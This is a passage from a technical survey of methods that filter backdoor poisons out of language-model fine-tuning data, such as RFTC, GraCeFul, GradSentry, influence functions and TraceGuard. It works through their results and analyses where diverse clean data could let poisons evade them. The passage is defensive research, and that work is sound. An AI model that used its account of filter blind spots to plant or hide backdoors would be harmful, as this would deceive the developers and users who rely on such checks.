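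That seems to have happened on FreebaseQA. When Wu, Cheng and colleagues plotted Llama-2's hidden states, the clean examples formed two clusters some distance apart, and so did the poisons. A filter that keeps only the largest cluster would delete the smaller clean one. Their own method, GraCeFul, clusters gradients instead and had much higher precision. FreebaseQA contains only short trivia questions in one prompt format, so a mixture that includes code, mathematics and chat would probably have more clean clusters.

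### RFTC and tight groups of responses

*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents RFTC, a two-stage filter that uses the wording of responses instead of a model's activations.

RFTC uses a small reference model, which the defender assumes lacks the same backdoor, to write a second response to each prompt. It then splits the dataset's response into sentences and measures what percentage of each sentence's two-word sequences also occur in the reference response. If any sentence scores below 10%, RFTC treats the example as suspicious. Scoring each sentence separately prevents a long, normal response from hiding a short malicious addition.

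RFTC then represents each suspicious response by its TF-IDF vector, which gives a high weight to words that are frequent in that response but rare in the others. K-means groups the vectors into at most ten clusters. For each cluster $C_j$ with centre $\mu_j$, RFTC computes the average distance of its members from the centre:

$$D_j = \frac{1}{|C_j|}\sum_{i \in C_j} \|u_i - \mu_j\|,$$

where $u_i$ is the TF-IDF vector of response $i$. It keeps the cluster with the largest $D_j$ as clean and discards all the others. The reasoning is that poisoned responses repeat the same malicious text, so they lie close together, while clean responses vary.

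Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested RFTC on two sets of Chinese-English translations (IWSLT2017 and WMT18) and on CoQA, a set of questions and answers about passages. They used three kinds of trigger and poisoned 1% to 5% of the data. In the main tests, RFTC caught 95.9% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples with a false positive rate of 0.0%, and the attack success rate after retraining was 0% each time.

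Both stages are necessary when poisons are rare. The table shows results for 10,000 IWSLT2017 examples with 1% poisons, again across three triggers.

| Filter | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the reference model only | 100% | 14.7% to 14.9% |
| Clustering only | 67.8% to 99.7% | 23.2% to 43.8% |
| Both stages | 65.4% to 99.0% | 0.0% |

These are excellent results, apart from the one test with a recall of 65.4%. But translation suits the method unusually well, because a good translation tends to share many phrases with another translation of the same sentence, while two good answers to an open-ended request may share very few. Long clean answers are also more likely to be flagged, because RFTC uses the score of the lowest-scoring sentence. If each sentence in a clean answer independently had a 10% chance of falling below the cut-off, RFTC would flag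 about 65% of ten-sentence answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is hard to measure on tasks with open-ended answers.

The rule for choosing the clean cluster is also risky for a mixed dataset. Suppose the suspicious examples form five clusters, with average distances from the centre in brackets: open-ended chat (0.95), Python programs (0.85), answers in a fixed format (0.5), stock refusals (0.3) and poisons (0.2). Because the rule keeps only one cluster, RFTC would keep the chat and discard the other four, even the Python programs, which are far more varied than the poisons. Refusals and fixed-format answers are especially vulnerable because they repeat words, as many poisons do.

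The reference model would protect some of these examples, because a refusal worded the same as the model's own never reaches the clustering stage, though one worded differently might. The rule could also miss poisoned examples. The slanted answers in Yan and colleagues' attack share a topic but no fixed sentence, so they could end up in the loosest cluster, which RFTC keeps.

All of this is deduced from the rule, since there appears to be no published test of RFTC on a mixed instruction dataset. The closest evidence is a test without poisons on three datasets that each contain only one kind of task. RFTC removed 4.74% of IWSLT2017, 0.04% of WMT18 and 9.42% of CoQA. The false positive rate was higher without poisons than with them, probably because clean examples then made up the tighter clusters.

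### Several tasks in one speech model

Direct evidence about embeddings with several tasks comes from speech research. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) studied a model that listens to a recording, transcribes it, and reports the speaker's gender, age and emotion. They poisoned one task at a time, at rates of 5% or 7.5%, using a typewriter click as the trigger. They then applied activation clustering to the audio encoder's embeddings.

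With two clusters, the method failed on all four tasks. In the attacks on transcription, age and emotion, the clusters separated male speakers from female ones. In the attack on age, for example, one cluster was 98% male, and 35% of its recordings were poisoned. In the attack on gender, the clusters did not split by the speaker's real gender, which would have isolated the poisoned recordings because the attack labelled recordings of men as female.

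With four clusters, the poisoned recordings formed their own cluster in every attack. But Fortier and colleagues chose four by trial and error, knowing which recordings were poisoned. A defender without that knowledge wouldn't know how many clusters to use or which one to delete. In the attack on emotion, 84% of one cluster consisted of recordings of actors saying "It's eleven o'clock", one of only twelve sentences in that dataset. A filter that removes small or tight clusters could easily remove this one.

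Fortier and colleagues conclude that filters based on outliers within a class might not suit multitask settings, because the backdoor shares the embedding with more dominant features. This fits the explanation for the merged digits, because the speech model had to learn gender and wording for its other tasks, and both features appeared in the clusters.

Recordings are only partly comparable to instruction data. A speaker's voice is present throughout a recording, and the embeddings came from the audio encoder, not the language model that writes the answer. Each recording also supports several tasks, while most examples in an instruction mixture belong to one task. Text from different tasks could differ even more than voices do, but that needs measuring.

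### When topic and format outweigh the poisons

The covariance formula shows how far away the poisons have to be. Suppose a source makes up a share $w$ of the data, and its average embedding lies a distance $D$ from the average of everything else. It adds $w(1-w)D^2$ to the variance along the line between them. Poisons with share $\varepsilon$ at a distance $d$ from the clean average add $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$ along their own line. If the two lines are perpendicular and the remaining variance is equal along both, the poisons determine the top singular vector only if

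$$\frac{d}{D} > \sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}.$$

Code makes up 15.1% of the Tulu 3 mixture, which gives the following minimum distances.

| Share of poisons | Minimum distance, relative to the distance of code |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 3.6 |
| 0.1% | 11.3 |

At the 20% poisoning rate in Kim and Lee's experiments, the poisons can dominate even if they are slightly closer than the code, but at 0.1% they have to be 11 times as far away as the code. $D$ is probably large because code differs from chat in both topic and format, and adding two letters to an ordinary question to poison it may not move its embedding nearly as far.

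If code determines the direction, the filter also removes the wrong examples. Along that direction, the mean of the code examples would lie $0.85D$ from the overall mean, and the mean of the other examples would lie $0.15D$ from it. The score squares these distances, so they would add about 32 times as much to the scores of code examples as to those of the others, and the highest-scoring examples would mostly be code.

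Whitening helps with large sources because it limits how far their means can lie from the centre. Suppose a source makes up a fraction $w$ of the mixture, and its mean lies a distance $D$ from the mean of the remaining data. The source's mean is then $(1-w)D$ from the overall mean, and the variance along that direction is at least $w(1-w)D^2$. After whitening with the covariance of the whole mixture, the source's mean is therefore at most $\sqrt{(1-w)/w}$ standard deviations from the centre, however large $D$ is. This limit is 2.4 for all the code in Tulu 3, 13.7 for the 5,000 TableGPT prompts, and 62.6 for the 240 hardcoded prompts.

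A robust estimator might treat a very small source as corruption and leave it out of the covariance, so the limit would not apply. SPECTRE therefore seems more promising for a mixture than plain spectral signatures, but it would probably rank small clean sources near the top, alongside any poisoned examples.

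## Filters that use each example's gradient

A gradient may reveal more than an embedding because it reflects how training on an example would change the model. Two examples with similar gradients have similar effects even if their texts differ. For example, if the poisoned answers to a question about a prize and a question about a river both end with the same link, training on either one makes the link more probable. Two examples with the same loss can also change the model in different ways, which a loss filter cannot detect.

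A 7-billion-parameter model has a gradient with 7 billion entries, so filters use only a part of it. The usual choice is the output layer, the last matrix in the model, which turns activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In Llama-2-7B it has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns. For a response of $T$ tokens, the gradient of this layer is, up to a constant factor,

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - e_{y_t})\, h_t^{\top},$$

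where $h_t$ holds the activations just before token $t$, $p_t$ holds the probabilities that the model gives to every possible token, and $e_{y_t}$ is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for the others. Each term is an outer product, a matrix whose rows are all multiples of $h_t^{\top}$. A token that the model already expects contributes almost nothing, while a surprising token contributes a lot.

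### GraCeFul

Wu, Cheng and colleagues designed GraCeFul for the same question-answering datasets on which they tested CUBE. It runs before any fine-tuning, in four steps:

1. Compute the output-layer gradient of each example.
2. Apply a two-dimensional cosine transform, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of waves, and keep the slowest-varying 1/64 of them.
3. Compress the result to 32 dimensions.
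4. Split the examples into two groups with hierarchical clustering, which merges the most similar groups step by step, and delete the smaller one.

The transform comes from earlier work in which models learned backdoors faster than ordinary tasks, and the difference appeared in the low frequencies. It is unclear how much the transform contributes here. The rows of the matrix are ordered by token ID, so a low-frequency pattern across them has no obvious meaning, and the published ablations vary only the layer and the clustering algorithm.

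With Llama-2-7B and 10% poisons, GraCeFul caught 98.4% to 100% of the poisons in three of the datasets, with almost no false positives. On WebQA it caught 87% to 89%, leaving 37 to 43 of the 340 poisons in the data, and removed essentially no clean examples. Even so, the attack success rate after training was 0% in all twelve tests. That rate counts only responses that match the attacker's text exactly, so Wu and colleagues describe it as a lower bound. Accuracy on clean questions fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. When GraCeFul used gradients from the first attention layer instead, the attacks still succeeded 60% to 99% of the time.

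These results are far better than CUBE's, but the datasets suit the method. The attacker's invitation to click a link is about a dozen tokens long, while a normal answer is about five. The invitation therefore makes up most of a poisoned response and probably dominates its gradient. In a 400-token chat answer, it would be 3% of the tokens. Those tokens would still affect the gradient more than their number suggests, because the model gives them low probability, but the gradients might cluster by programming language or subject instead. GraCeFul would then delete the smaller of two clean groups, because it always deletes one group, even from a dataset without poisons. This is a deduction, because these papers test GraCeFul only on question answering.

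### GradSentry

Zhao, Xu and colleagues avoid clustering by giving each gradient a score of its own. GradSentry starts with the first eighth of the rows and the first eighth of the columns of $G$. Any matrix is a sum of perpendicular patterns, and its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the strengths of those patterns. GradSentry takes the 16 largest and turns them into shares:

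$$q_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{16}\sigma_l}.$$

The score is the entropy of these shares, divided by its largest possible value:

$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} q_j \log q_j.$$

The score is near 0 when one pattern dominates the gradient and 1 when 16 patterns are equally strong. Zhao, Xu and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher because the model has to learn both the normal task and the attacker's behaviour from each one, which spreads the gradient over more patterns.

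GradSentry removes every example that scores above a threshold. To choose the threshold, it fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores and takes the lowest point between the peak closest to 0 and the peak closest to 1. If the curve doesn't have two clear peaks, it uses a threshold of 0.7.

The main tests use Llama-2-7B and the four datasets from the GraCeFul experiments, with 10% of examples poisoned. They cover the three earlier attacks and a fourth whose trigger is a biblical writing style. The table gives the ranges across the four attacks. Its last column shows the thresholds that would have given the highest F1, which a defender could find only by knowing which examples were poisoned.

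| Dataset | GraCeFul recall | GraCeFul F1 | GradSentry recall | GradSentry F1 | Best GradSentry threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 88.5% to 89.7% | 93.9% to 94.6% | 100% | 69.7% to 73.4% | 0.813 to 0.822 |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% to 99.9% | 0.755 to 0.758 |
| CoQA | 99.0% to 100% | 99.5% to 100% | 100% | 99.6% to 99.7% | 0.756 to 0.759 |
| NQ | 98.4% to 99.6% | 99.2% to 99.8% | 100% | 97.4% to 97.7% | 0.749 to 0.754 |

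GradSentry found every poisoned example, and the attack success rate after training was 0% throughout. On WebQA its precision was only 54% to 58%, so it removed about 250 to 300 of the 3,061 clean examples along with the 340 poisoned ones. On the other datasets it removed fewer than 30 clean examples each time.

GradSentry's recall stayed at 100% when Zhao, Xu and colleagues varied the share of poisons from 1% to 90%. GraCeFul fails once poisons are the majority, because it treats the smaller group as poisoned. At shares of 5% or less, GradSentry's F1 averaged 82%, still well above that of the two clustering methods. If GradSentry removed 8% of the clean examples in WebQA when only 1% of the data was poisoned, its precision would be about 11%.

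### Response length and entropy

The formula for $G$ suggests a simpler explanation for these results. Each response token adds one outer product, and a sum of $T$ outer products has at most $T$ singular values above zero. With fewer than 16 tokens, the score therefore cannot exceed $\log T / \log 16$, whatever the response says. (This assumes that the loss covers only the response, as is usual in instruction tuning.)

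| Response tokens | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 16 or more | 1.00 |

A typical clean response has about five tokens, too few to reach any of the best thresholds in the earlier table. Poisoned responses have a dozen more tokens and can reach them, so GradSentry may be detecting length as much as poisoning. Zhao, Xu and colleagues do not compare it with a filter that removes the longest responses, which might do almost as well on this data.

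Length could also explain the false positives on WebQA. The training prompts for that dataset ask for all correct answers as a list, and some questions have many. FreebaseQA uses the same prompt, but its trivia questions usually have a single answer. WebQA could easily include a few hundred long lists and still average 5.2 tokens, but nobody has published the scores by length.

In a mixed dataset, most clean responses in code, mathematics and chat are much longer than 16 tokens, so the upper limit would no longer protect them. They wouldn't necessarily all score high, though. Suppose a 200-token response has four surprising tokens that contribute perpendicular patterns of strength 1, and the next 12 patterns have strength 0.05. Its score is 0.69, below all the best thresholds in the table. A long program with predictable syntax might look like this. A long answer in which many different tokens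 are mildly surprising would score much higher, and it might still be good training data.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, measured a closely related quantity on clean data. Their effective rank is the exponential of the same kind of entropy, taken over all singular values:

$$R = \exp\Big(-\sum_j q_j \log q_j\Big).$$

It is roughly the number of patterns that share the gradient. For comparison, a GradSentry score of 0.75 corresponds to eight equally strong patterns. Li, Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B and took gradients from the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text. In two instruction datasets, they compared the 200 examples that GPT-4o rated easiest with the 200 it rated hardest. They also compared easier and harder mathematics problems with long step-by-step solutions. The figures are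 for the last of the four matrices in each attention layer.

| Clean data | Effective rank, easier examples | Effective rank, harder examples |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM instructions | 20.7 | 167.8 |
| Magpie instructions | 151.7 | 195.1 |
| Mathematics with long solutions | 263.1 | 509.9 |

Clean examples differ by a factor of almost 25 here, with the long mathematics solutions at the top. Li, Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they sorted WizardLM by three other measures of quality, and they treat high effective rank as a sign of good data. Some of the difference probably comes from length, which they do not separate from quality. Either way, a filter that removes examples with high-entropy gradients might remove the best mathematics in the mixture first.

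The evidence is indirect because GradSentry uses the output layer and only 16 singular values. Zhao, Xu and colleagues justify that number by showing that the first 16 hold nearly all of the gradient's strength. This must be true for answers of about five tokens, because the gradient has at most one nonzero singular value per token, and a poisoned answer of 17 tokens has at most one beyond the first 16. For long responses, 16 may be too few. The score would then depend on how evenly the gradient's strength is spread across the 16 largest values and ignore the rest.

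GradSentry divides its score by the sum of the singular values, which should help with safety data because the large gradients that Zhang and colleagues measured for fixed refusals would not raise the score by themselves. The upper limit in the table would also help with short stock refusals, but not with refusals of several sentences.

### A valley between clean sources

GradSentry sets its threshold on the assumption that clean examples form one peak and poisons the other. In a mixture, the clean sources alone could form several peaks. Suppose 30% of the clean examples are short labels and factual answers with scores around 0.45, and 70% are chat, code and mathematics with scores around 0.85, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest point between the two peaks is about 0.65, so GradSentry would delete nearly all the chat, code and mathematics, whether or not the data contained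 poisons.

The published results include a case where the automatic threshold failed on a single dataset. In tests with gradients from other parts of the model, those from one matrix in the middle of Llama-2-7B separated poisoned from clean examples well, and the best threshold gave an F1 of 95.4%. The automatic threshold gave 18.2%, the same F1 as deleting the entire dataset when 10% of it is poisoned.

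A fixed threshold would avoid false valleys, but the best threshold varies from 0.75 to 0.82 between datasets. It also depends on the model. On FreebaseQA, it was around 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral but often around 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia. All four datasets contain short answers to factual questions, so the best thresholds for Python and open-ended chat could differ more. Running GradSentry on a clean mixture and plotting the scores by source would answer most of these questions.

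### Influence functions

GraCeFul and GradSentry look at a training example's gradient without asking which behaviour it affects. An influence function estimates how a model's loss on one test example would change if a particular training example had been left out. Let $\theta$ be the parameters after training on $N$ examples, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Leaving out example $z$ changes the parameters by approximately $\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, so the loss on a test example $q$ changes by approximately

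$$\Delta L(q) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

A large positive value means $z$ helps the model with $q$, and a large negative value means $z$ hurts the model on $q$. $H$ has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so in practice researchers approximate its inverse.

A poisoned example should have a large influence on test examples that contain the trigger, but a defender doesn't know the trigger. Li (2025), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, tries to avoid needing it by changing the meaning of the test examples. If a positive film review is made negative, an ordinary training example that used to help should now do harm. But if a poisoned example trains the model to answer "positive" whenever James Bond appears, its influence should stay the same. The method flags training examples whose influence is strong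 both before and after the change.

Li repeated Wan and colleagues' James Bond attack on T5-small, with 50,000 examples from ten tasks, of which 1,000 were poisons. When Li added "Sorry, NOT" before each test example and exclamation marks after it, the method flagged 653 examples. Only 23 were poisons, a precision of 3.5%, compared with 2% for random selection. Li used the 100 test examples with the highest concentration of trigger words, an advantage that a real defender would lack. Removing the examples with the highest loss did worse, as none of the top 1,000 were poisons.

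An ensemble of six transformations did much better. The transformations include replacing words with their opposites, paraphrasing and reordering clauses. One version flags examples whose influence varies most across the transformations, and reached 100% recall and 66% precision, for an F1 of 79.5%. Another requires agreement between different types of transformation, and reached 91% recall and 100% precision, for an F1 of 95.2%.

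These figures come from 1,000 sentences, 3.3% of them poisoned, in SST-2, a single dataset of film reviews. For the same sentences, Li lists a single transformation with 100% recall and 3.5% precision, so it flags about 940 of the 1,000. The ensemble is clearly better on film reviews, but there is no corresponding result for the ten tasks, so these figures do not show that it solves the problem on multi-task data.

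Reversing the meaning of other kinds of text is also harder. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Li put "What is the opposite of" in front of each question. Many influences changed sign, but less cleanly than for reviews. With 1% poisons, 6 of the 10 highest-ranked examples were poisons, but only 15 of the top 100. Removing those 100 and retraining still reduced the attacker's output to zero. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so most of the poisons probably stayed in the data, and the ones with the strongest influence may have caused most of the attack's effect. Defining an opposite is even harder for a request to write a Python function or plan a holiday.

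Influence functions are one kind of data attribution method, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, tests whether they can find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations from the chat dataset UltraChat. The methods performed substantially worse on a heterogeneous version of the test, which added examples of safe behaviour as distractors. The unsafe examples are not backdoor poisons, but the result supports the concern that legitimate safety data makes harmful data harder to find.

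### Contributors with few or uneven examples

Clustering the gradients of one source at a time might help with mixed data, but a small source may have too few examples. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (*ProtegoFed*, 2026) encountered this problem in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without showing one another their data. They divided WebQA evenly among ten contributors, giving each about 340 examples, 10% of them poisoned, and ran GraCeFul separately on each part. Recall fell to between 47% and 79%, precision was as low as 14%, and the attacks still succeeded 22% to 92% of the time.

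ProtegoFed lets the contributors filter their data together without exchanging examples. Each contributor clusters its own gradients and sends the average of its largest cluster to a central server. The server clusters these averages and sends back the average of the largest group as a reference point for clean data. Each contributor then adds the reference point to its own gradients, clusters them again and keeps only the examples in the cluster that contains the point. ProtegoFed uses gradients from a small set of added parameters in the last layer, because the output layer has too many dimensions for clustering a few hundred examples.

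With 25 contributors and 10% of the data poisoned, ProtegoFed caught 92% to 100% of the poisons across the four datasets and four attacks. It also worked when the share of poisons differed between contributors. In the hardest of these settings, where poisons could outnumber clean examples at some contributors, it caught about 50% of the poisons without the shared reference point and nearly 100% with it. Without that reference point, a contributor with mostly poisoned data would mistake the poisoned cluster for the clean one.

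The method still depends on clean examples being alike. In each experiment by Zhao, Hu and colleagues, the contributors all held parts of the same question-answering dataset, so one reference point could represent everyone's clean data. If one contributor had Python programs and the others had conversations, the server would probably leave the Python average out of its largest group. The contributor with the programs would then receive a reference point for conversations, and the method would delete any programs outside that point's cluster as poisoned. A mixed dataset would need several reference points, and the server would have to decide which small groups of averages came from unusual tasks and which came from poisoned data.

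### Computing costs

The output layer is the last step of the model, so computing its gradient takes little more work than running the model on the example once. The times in the table for the first three filters come from tests by Zhao, Xu and colleagues on the four question-answering datasets.

| Filter | Model | Training examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSentry | Llama-2-7B | 3,401 to 5,000 | 99 to 209 seconds |
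| GraCeFul | Llama-2-7B | 3,401 to 5,000 | 194 to 584 seconds |
| CUBE | Llama-2-7B | 3,401 to 5,000 | 249 to 964 seconds |
| Influence functions, six transformations | T5-small | 1,000 | up to 4 hours |

Wu and colleagues measured longer times on smaller graphics processors. On CoQA, GraCeFul took 40 minutes and CUBE took 114. Ordinary fine-tuning took 252 minutes on the same machines, so either filter is practical at this size. ProtegoFed added about 13 seconds to a training run on WebQA.

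The differences in time and storage grow with the dataset. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example and stores one number for each, so a dataset the size of the Tulu 3 mixture would take 5 to 13 hours on one processor, or longer because its responses are longer. GraCeFul keeps about 2 million numbers per example before compressing them. At four bytes per number, this takes 41 gigabytes for 5,000 examples and 7.7 terabytes for the Tulu 3 mixture. Hierarchical clustering may then have to compare about 440 billion pairs of examples. At the rate in the table, influence functions with six transformations would take about five months on one processor for a model with roughly a hundredth as many parameters as Llama-2-7B.

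## What tests on clean, mixed and single-source data have found

Most of the problems that mixed data could cause for these filters are inferred from how the filters work. The most direct test would run one filter several times on the same poisoned examples, changing only the clean examples around them. None of the experiments below does exactly that with a filter for instruction data. The closest ones leave out the poisoned examples, use captioned images, or examine the trained model instead of the dataset.

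### Filtering data without poisons

Zhao and colleagues compared three filters on poison-free versions of four question-answering datasets, where every example a filter removes is a false positive. CUBE clusters a model's activations, GraCeFul clusters gradients, and GradSentry scores each gradient individually.

The table gives the share of clean examples that each filter kept. The columns for poisoned data are calculated from recall and F1 in tests where 10% of the examples were poisoned with a rare trigger word.

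| Dataset | CUBE, no poisons | CUBE, 10% poisons | GraCeFul, no poisons | GraCeFul, 10% poisons | GradSentry, no poisons | GradSentry, 10% poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 79.45% | 80% | 52.46% | 100% | 89.36% | 91% |
| FreebaseQA | 66.16% | 66% | 95.70% | 100% | 99.94% | 100% |
| CoQA | 56.76% | 56% | 77.64% | 100% | 99.94% | 100% |
| NQ | 91.16% | 91% | 91.66% | 100% | 99.42% | 99% |
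| Average | 73.38% | 73% | 79.37% | 100% | 97.17% | 98% |

GraCeFul's results change the most between poisoned and clean data. On WebQA, it kept every clean example when the data contained poisons, but removed about 1,600 of the 3,401 examples (48%) when there were none. That is close to the largest possible loss, because GraCeFul always deletes the smaller of its two groups, which can't exceed half of the data.

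CUBE removed nearly the same share of clean examples whether or not the data was poisoned, so its false positives seem to come from the structure of the clean data. In the poisoned version of CoQA, CUBE removed about 44% of the clean examples, but accuracy after training fell only from 73.9% to 70.9%, probably because the remaining examples cover the same task. A mixed dataset might not contain such close substitutes for the examples removed.

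GradSentry kept more than 99% of three datasets and removed about 360 examples from WebQA. Short answers probably helped GradSentry, because an answer of average length, about five tokens, can't reach the default cut-off of 0.7. Most responses in a mixture like Tulu 3 are longer, so the average of 97.17% is not a good forecast for such data.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that clustering filters force clean examples into abnormal groups, especially when the clean data is diverse or lacks compact clusters. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the hardest dataset differed between filters. CUBE did worst on CoQA, while GraCeFul did worst on WebQA. Diversity might still be the cause if a dataset's activations can vary a lot while its gradients vary little, or vice versa.

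Each of these is a single dataset with one kind of task, so the results don't measure the effect of mixing. They do show that a filter can discard a large part of a fairly narrow dataset that contains no poisoned examples. A defender usually doesn't know whether a dataset is poisoned, so GraCeFul's near-perfect precision on poisoned data is less reassuring.

### Images and captions, alone and mixed

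Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard, their filter for images paired with text, on single sources and on a mixture. TraceGuard uses existing image and text encoders, the models that produce the embeddings, to compute six features of each example. Four compare the example's neighbours among the images with its neighbours among the texts. A photograph of a dog with a caption about a dog should have similar neighbours in both. The other two measure how often a phrase from the caption recurs in the dataset and whether deleting a phrase makes the caption more like those of similar images.

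A clean example may look odd on one feature for a harmless reason, so TraceGuard looks for agreement. It combines the features into five rankings and counts how many of them place example $i$ in their top tenth:

$$a_i = \sum_{v=1}^{5} \mathbf{1}\{r_v(i) \ge 0.9\},$$

where $r_v(i)$ is the example's percentile in ranking $v$. It then picks one ranking as a base and considers removing the top fraction $p$ of it. If $c(p)$ is the average count inside that fraction minus the average count outside it, TraceGuard chooses the $p$ that maximises

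$$p\,\big(c(p) - 2\big), \qquad c(p) \ge 1.$$

A later step can replace this set with examples that share an uncommon phrase or with a smaller group whose feature values are far more extreme than the rest.

Li and colleagues applied TraceGuard to clean data from CC3M (web images with captions from their pages) and from the COCO training and validation sets (photographs with captions written by people). They also combined equal numbers of examples from these three sets and CIRR, where the text describes how to change one image into another.

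| Source | Clean examples removed when filtered alone | Clean examples removed within the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 5.00% | 41.42% |
| CIRR | not reported | 25.77% |
| COCO, training part | 10.00% | 7.07% |
| COCO, validation part | 5.01% | 5.73% |
| All four together | – | 20.00% |

The overall rates are coarse because TraceGuard selects its initial removal from only eleven fractions: 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and then every ten points up to 70%. The rates of 5%, 10% and 20% almost exactly match fractions on this list, so a small change in the data could have moved any of them by several points. The list also has no zero, and if no fraction reaches the minimum contrast, TraceGuard starts with the top 1%, so it has no clear way to leave a clean dataset unchanged.

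CC3M made up a quarter of the mixture but about 52% of the examples TraceGuard removed, while the two COCO parts made up half of the mixture and 16% of the removals. TraceGuard removed CC3M examples at about eight times the rate it did when filtering CC3M alone, because the overall removal rate was four times as high and CC3M's share of the removals was twice its share of the data. The coarse grid alone does not explain this second factor. If the filter had removed only 5% of the mixture in the same proportions, CC3M would still have lost about 10% of its examples.

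CC3M's losses have at least two possible explanations. COCO supplied half of the examples, so it may have largely defined what was normal. Or web captions may fit their images more loosely than captions written for the purpose, in which case CC3M would rank high beside COCO whatever its share. Repeating the test with different proportions would help to tell these explanations apart. Either way, a source doesn't have to be tiny to have such losses, since CC3M was as large as any other part of the mixture.

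Agreement among features did not prevent these errors. When Li and colleagues filtered CC3M alone, TraceGuard removed 43% of the examples that ranked in the top tenth on at least three features, and 3% of those that did so on none. In the mixture, the figures were 35% and 15%. In the COCO validation part, they were 3% and 5%, the reverse of the intended pattern. Agreement should be most useful when clean examples look odd for unrelated reasons. In a mixture, a whole source may differ from the others on several features at once, so that agreement reflects where an example came from.

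Over 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. Its highest false positive rate, 16.2%, was for an attack on a model trained on COCO and chest X-rays. This fits the concern about mixed data, but the attack differed too, so the clean mixture may not be the reason. In another test, which used one attack at four poisoning rates below 5%, TraceGuard removed 10% of the data each time but none of the poisons.

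These results carry over to instruction data only loosely. Li and colleagues tested a single mixture, and most of TraceGuard's features require an image for every text. The results also depend heavily on the encoder. On one poisoned dataset, filtering with either of two encoders removed every poisoned example, but the false positive rate was 7.4% with one and 49.9% with the other. A similar method could compare prompts with responses, but its false positive rate would have to be tested separately.

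### The same poisons with different benign data

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) kept the poisons and the detector the same and changed the surrounding benign text. Their detector audits a trained model and does not remove examples, so it has no false positive rate in the sense used for filters. But it has to solve the related problem of separating the effect of poisons from the effects of ordinary training.

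The attack adds examples of one task, such as writing a short verse, whose responses contain a chosen word, sentence or kind of item. There is no separate trigger, because the task itself sets off the behaviour. The audit has two stages:

1. Compare the next-token probabilities of the model before and after fine-tuning, on prompts from 141 candidate tasks. Shortlist the three tasks with the largest average difference.
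2. Sample responses to those tasks from both models. Report poisoning if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the original model's.

In the main experiment, each model trained on poisons and 1,000 benign examples from 20 tasks. For 12 models with 30 poisons each, Sun and colleagues then replaced the benign data with examples from 40 or 100 tasks, or with 1,000 chat examples from Tulu 3. The audit detected the poisoning and identified the right task for 8 of the 12 models with 20 tasks, but for at most 2 with 40 or 100 tasks. With the Tulu 3 data, it did so for 8 models, including all 7 on which the attack had succeeded.

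With the extra tasks, detection failed in the first stage because benign tasks pushed the poisoned task out of the top three. When Sun and colleagues gave the second stage the right task, it found every successful attack in every setting. One added task, combining sentences, ranked first on every model simply because training on it had changed the model's predictions. Expanding the shortlist to ten tasks restored the number of correct reports to 8 for both 40 and 100 tasks, but the second stage then had to generate 3.3 times as much text.

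A filter that removes a fixed number of top-ranked examples could fail in the same way if legitimate outliers rank above the poisoned ones. Extending the list would then delete more clean examples, whereas in the earlier case it only meant generating more text.

When the benign data was 1,000 chat examples from Tulu 3, the poisoned task ranked in the top three for all 12 models, which shows that varied data does not always make detection harder. None of the chat examples came from the candidate tasks, so the poisons were the only training data from any of them. Detection seems to depend on whether the benign data competes with the poisons on the detector's score. However, the test did not use the full Tulu 3 mixture, and 12 models per setting is a small number.

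Ordinary training also caused a few false alarms. In three runs with different random seeds, the audit flagged the same one of 30 clean models each time. It also flagged one or two of another 48 clean models, each fine-tuned on a different task. The recurring alarms came from "make sure" in summaries of dialogues and "record" in sentences written from tables. The models had learned both from benign training data, and the second stage can't distinguish such wording from planted wording.

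Two other tests found that the comparison with the original model and the shortlist of tasks both reduce false alarms. Without the comparison, the second stage detected 107 of 108 poisoned models but also raised an alarm in 96 of 430 checks on clean models. With the comparison, it detected 64 of the poisoned models and raised no false alarms in those checks. When Sun and colleagues ran the second stage without the shortlist, on all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because more tasks gave more chances for a harmless phrase to recur.

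Auditing may complement a filter but can hardly replace one. In the main experiment, the complete audit identified the right task for 45 of 53 successful attacks. It did not show which examples were poisoned, though knowing the task would narrow the search. It also relies on the attacker's task being among the candidates. When Sun and colleagues removed that task from the list, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

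### A single source does not guarantee detection

Clean examples that resemble one another help a filter only if the poisons look different from them. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested detection on OpenMathInstruct-2, a dataset of math problems and solutions. Their poisons make the trained model more likely to reveal questions that other people contributed. They mixed 100 poisons with 5,040 benign examples and tried three text anomaly detectors.

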